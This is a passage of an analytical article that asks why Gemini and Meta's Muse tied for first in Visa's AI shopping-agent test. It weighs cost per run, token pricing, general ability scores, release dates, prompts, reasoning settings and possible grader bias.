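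If so, the app's advantages did not count. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and uses a built-in browser that the user can watch. It can also draw on the user's personal information, which could help a lot in real shopping. Muse would need to ask fewer questions if it already had information about the family's phone and games console, but no model in Visa's test had prior information about the television shopper.

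Meta's shopping feature is even less likely to have played a part. Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Debuts Revamped AI Model that Draws on its Social Media Prowess* (2026) reported that shopping was a big part of the April announcement of the first Muse model. But Ynet News' *Meta unveils Muse Spark AI model to regain ground* describes a "shopping mode" that suggests products using styling and brand content from creators people follow on Meta's apps. That content might help someone choose a jacket, but it wouldn't show whether a television supports HDR10+.

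Google's best-known work on AI shopping is also separate from its models. It published the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard way for agents to find products and coordinate purchases, and the Agent Payments Protocol, which links a payment to what the user authorised. Visa's test ended before payment, and publishing a protocol doesn't train a model to ask about a budget. OpenAI has a similar standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but the OpenAI model that Roberts names came sixth. Google's October document on Gemini 4 Argon covers the model's safety and doesn't help explain the lead.

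### More spending per run

The five models with the highest average cost per run passed 67.1% of their runs, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest. Here is how that compares with the gap in discovery, with the middle group calculated from the totals:

| Models grouped by | Top five | Middle 12 | Bottom five | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden requirements uncovered | 70.2% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 25.8 points |
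| Cost per run | 67.1% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 16.9 points |

The gap between the cheapest and costliest models is probably real. If each model's runs count as 26 independent runs, the 95% range is roughly 5 to 28 points. The gap is 15 points in the Taiwanese figures that 蘇 reported. Most of it is between the middle group and the costliest models, which are 11 points apart, compared with 6 points between the middle group and the cheapest.

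The discovery gap is nine points larger than the 17-point spending gap, but this is weak evidence that questioning explains the lead better than spending does. The difference is within the margin of error for such small groups, and the discovery gap is partly built into the score. The spending gap isn't, because Visa's pass rule doesn't include cost.

#### Three ways to run up a bill

A company that offers a model to developers usually charges by the token:

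cost of a run = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Larger models tend to cost more per token, but the price also depends on what the company wants to charge. Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) lists the newer Muse Wonder at $4, so the input for the same conversation would cost over three times as much.

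Long conversations are expensive because the software normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens of questions, answers and product details, ten turns require 110,000 input tokens in total and 20 turns require 420,000. At the prices above, the input for a ten-turn run costs 44 cents with Muse Wonder, and the input for a 20-turn run costs 53 cents with Muse Spark 1.1. The two bills are similar, but one reflects a dearer model and the other a longer conversation. (Discounts for repeated text reduce both. Muse Spark 1.1's price for such text is $0.15 per million tokens.)

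Reasoning also adds to the cost, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer and companies generally charge for these as output. Muse Spark 1.1 has six reasoning settings, from none to extra high. At its output price of $4.25 per million tokens, 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn would add 8.5 cents to a ten-turn run whose input costs 14 cents.

Visa's cost finding could therefore mean that larger models shop better, that thinking longer helps, or that longer conversations uncover more. In the last case, the cost gap and the discovery gap would partly measure the same difference. Cost can also depend on how a run goes. An agent that buys the first television it sees has a cheap run but usually fails, and one that searches the catalogue aimlessly has an expensive run and may also fail.

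#### Did the leaders spend more?

Visa's chart plots every model's cost, but neither its announcement nor Roberts's text gives the figure for either leader. The group totals leave these possibilities:

| Leaders among the five costliest models | Average pass rate of the other models in that group |
|---|---|
| Both | 57.0% |
| One | 63.3% |
| Neither | 67.1% |

If Gemini and Muse were both in the group of expensive models, the other three models in it did barely better than the 54.7% average of the 20 models behind the leaders. The cost finding would then mostly reflect the success of Gemini and Muse, so it could hardly explain that success. If neither was in the group, they came first without spending the most. Cost is a stronger explanation if only one of them was in the group, but then it could explain only that model's result.

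Gemini and Muse were not both among the five cheapest models. Those five passed 113 runs in total. If they had included both leaders, which passed 74 runs between them, the other three would have had to tie for last place with 13 passes each.

Muse Wonder is not a budget model. It costs about 50 times as much per task as Meta's small model, according to Artificial Analysis in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026). The success of Google's Flash models in Agentic Commerce World suggests that a Gemini model can shop well without being expensive.

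The most direct test would run one model with different amounts of effort. Du and colleagues did something close to this by cutting off their recorded runs early. Stopping after 50 tool calls instead of 100 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0 points for Kimi K2.6. Calls 76 to 100 added 0.57 points on average. Extra effort helped these models a little, but by far less than 17 points.

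### Greater general ability

Roberts's explanation probably holds for the bottom of the table. A model that passes 29% of its runs is likely to be weaker at most things than one that passes 82%. It is much less convincing at the top, because Muse Wonder has a fairly low score on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Index score | Reported | Place in Visa's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November | Probably not tested |
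| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | October | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | October | Unknown |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | October | Probably not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | October | Unknown |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | November | 1st (tied) |

The October scores come from Chen, and the November scores come from Artificial Analysis's pages. Scores from different months may not be strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index.

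The two Muse models are 12 points apart, so it matters which one Visa used. At launch, developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding product, could use the Full version. As an outside company running 45 automated shopping conversations, Visa almost certainly used Muse Wonder.

Visa may well have tested an older Claude than Claude Fable 5.2, so comparing that model's general score of 65 with Muse Wonder's 44 is probably a mistake. It is fairer to compare Muse Wonder with the Claude and OpenAI models available in October, though which of them took part is unknown. If the Claude in third place was Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, or the OpenAI model in sixth was GPT-6 Astra, Muse Wonder finished ahead of a model with a much higher general score, and general ability would be a poor explanation for Muse's success. If both were older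 or smaller models, Muse Wonder's result may be consistent with its general score.

#### New models against older ones

The release dates make the second possibility plausible. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported on 2 September that Gemini 4 was still in training and that OpenAI would release Astra soon. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October, 24 days before Visa published its results. Unless Visa had early access, it must have tested both leading models shortly before publication, but it could have tested the others months earlier.

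Scores can rise sharply between model generations. On a cleaned-up set of τ-bench's airline tasks, Princeton University reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 71.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82.1%. In the Flash line, the score rose from 59.0% for Gemini 2.5 to 80.8% for Gemini 3.5. Both gains, of about 10 and 22 points, are larger than the leaders' 6.7-point lead over the Claude model, and the Flash gain is also larger than their 17.8-point lead over the OpenAI model. If Visa compared the newest Gemini and Muse models with older Claude and GPT models, the ranking may reflect release dates more than which company builds the best shopping agent.

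General ability also doesn't predict how models rank within a single shopping benchmark. Mistral Medium 3.5 was ninth of ten on the 200 tasks in Agentic Commerce World and sixth with the large catalogue. GPT-5.6 Luna went from last to seventh, tied with Claude Sonnet 5. Only the tasks changed, so Visa's 15 scenarios may well suit some strong models better than others.

### Test conditions

Nobody outside Visa can yet say how much the test conditions affected the ranking. They could partly explain the Gemini and Muse lead only if they helped some models more than others.

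The instructions given to the models could easily have affected their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 asked only 0.3 questions per task in EComAgentBench. A model that asks so few questions would almost never discover several hidden requirements, yet a Claude model passed 76% of its runs in Visa's test. Either newer Claude models ask more questions, or Visa's set-up encouraged them to. If the set-up was the reason, a different prompt might move Claude up or down several places while hardly affecting a model that asks questions anyway.

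Reasoning settings are another possible explanation. A model with six settings can perform almost like six different models. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.2 score "max", which suggests the highest effort, and the model might well score lower at a lower setting. Fan and colleagues used each company's default settings and allowed 240 seconds per request. That is a reasonable way to treat companies alike, but one company's default may involve far more reasoning than another's. Gemini and Muse may have had settings that allowed more reasoning in Visa's test.

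The tools also matter. If a search returned only a few products at a time, models that keep looking would have an advantage, and Fan and colleagues noticed this persistence in Gemini. A search that returned the whole catalogue at once would remove that advantage.

#### Could Gemini have been talking to itself?

If the simulated shopper or the grader ran on a Google model, Gemini might have had an advantage. A simulated shopper running on Gemini might respond well to questions worded the way Gemini would word them, and a grader running on Gemini might be more likely to judge that such a question had uncovered a requirement.

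Du and colleagues show how to limit this risk. They used a Gemini model as the grader but tested no Gemini models, and they fixed the correct value of every requirement before the grader saw any answers. Nearly all the correct results were exact matches, which did not depend on the grader's judgement. For one model, they also checked by hand 161 of the grader's judgements in cases where the agent had chosen a different product, and found no mistakes.

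Whichever models Visa used, a shared origin is a weak explanation for the result as a whole. Using a Google model as the shopper or grader might have helped Gemini, but there is no obvious reason it would have helped Meta's Muse, which got the same score.
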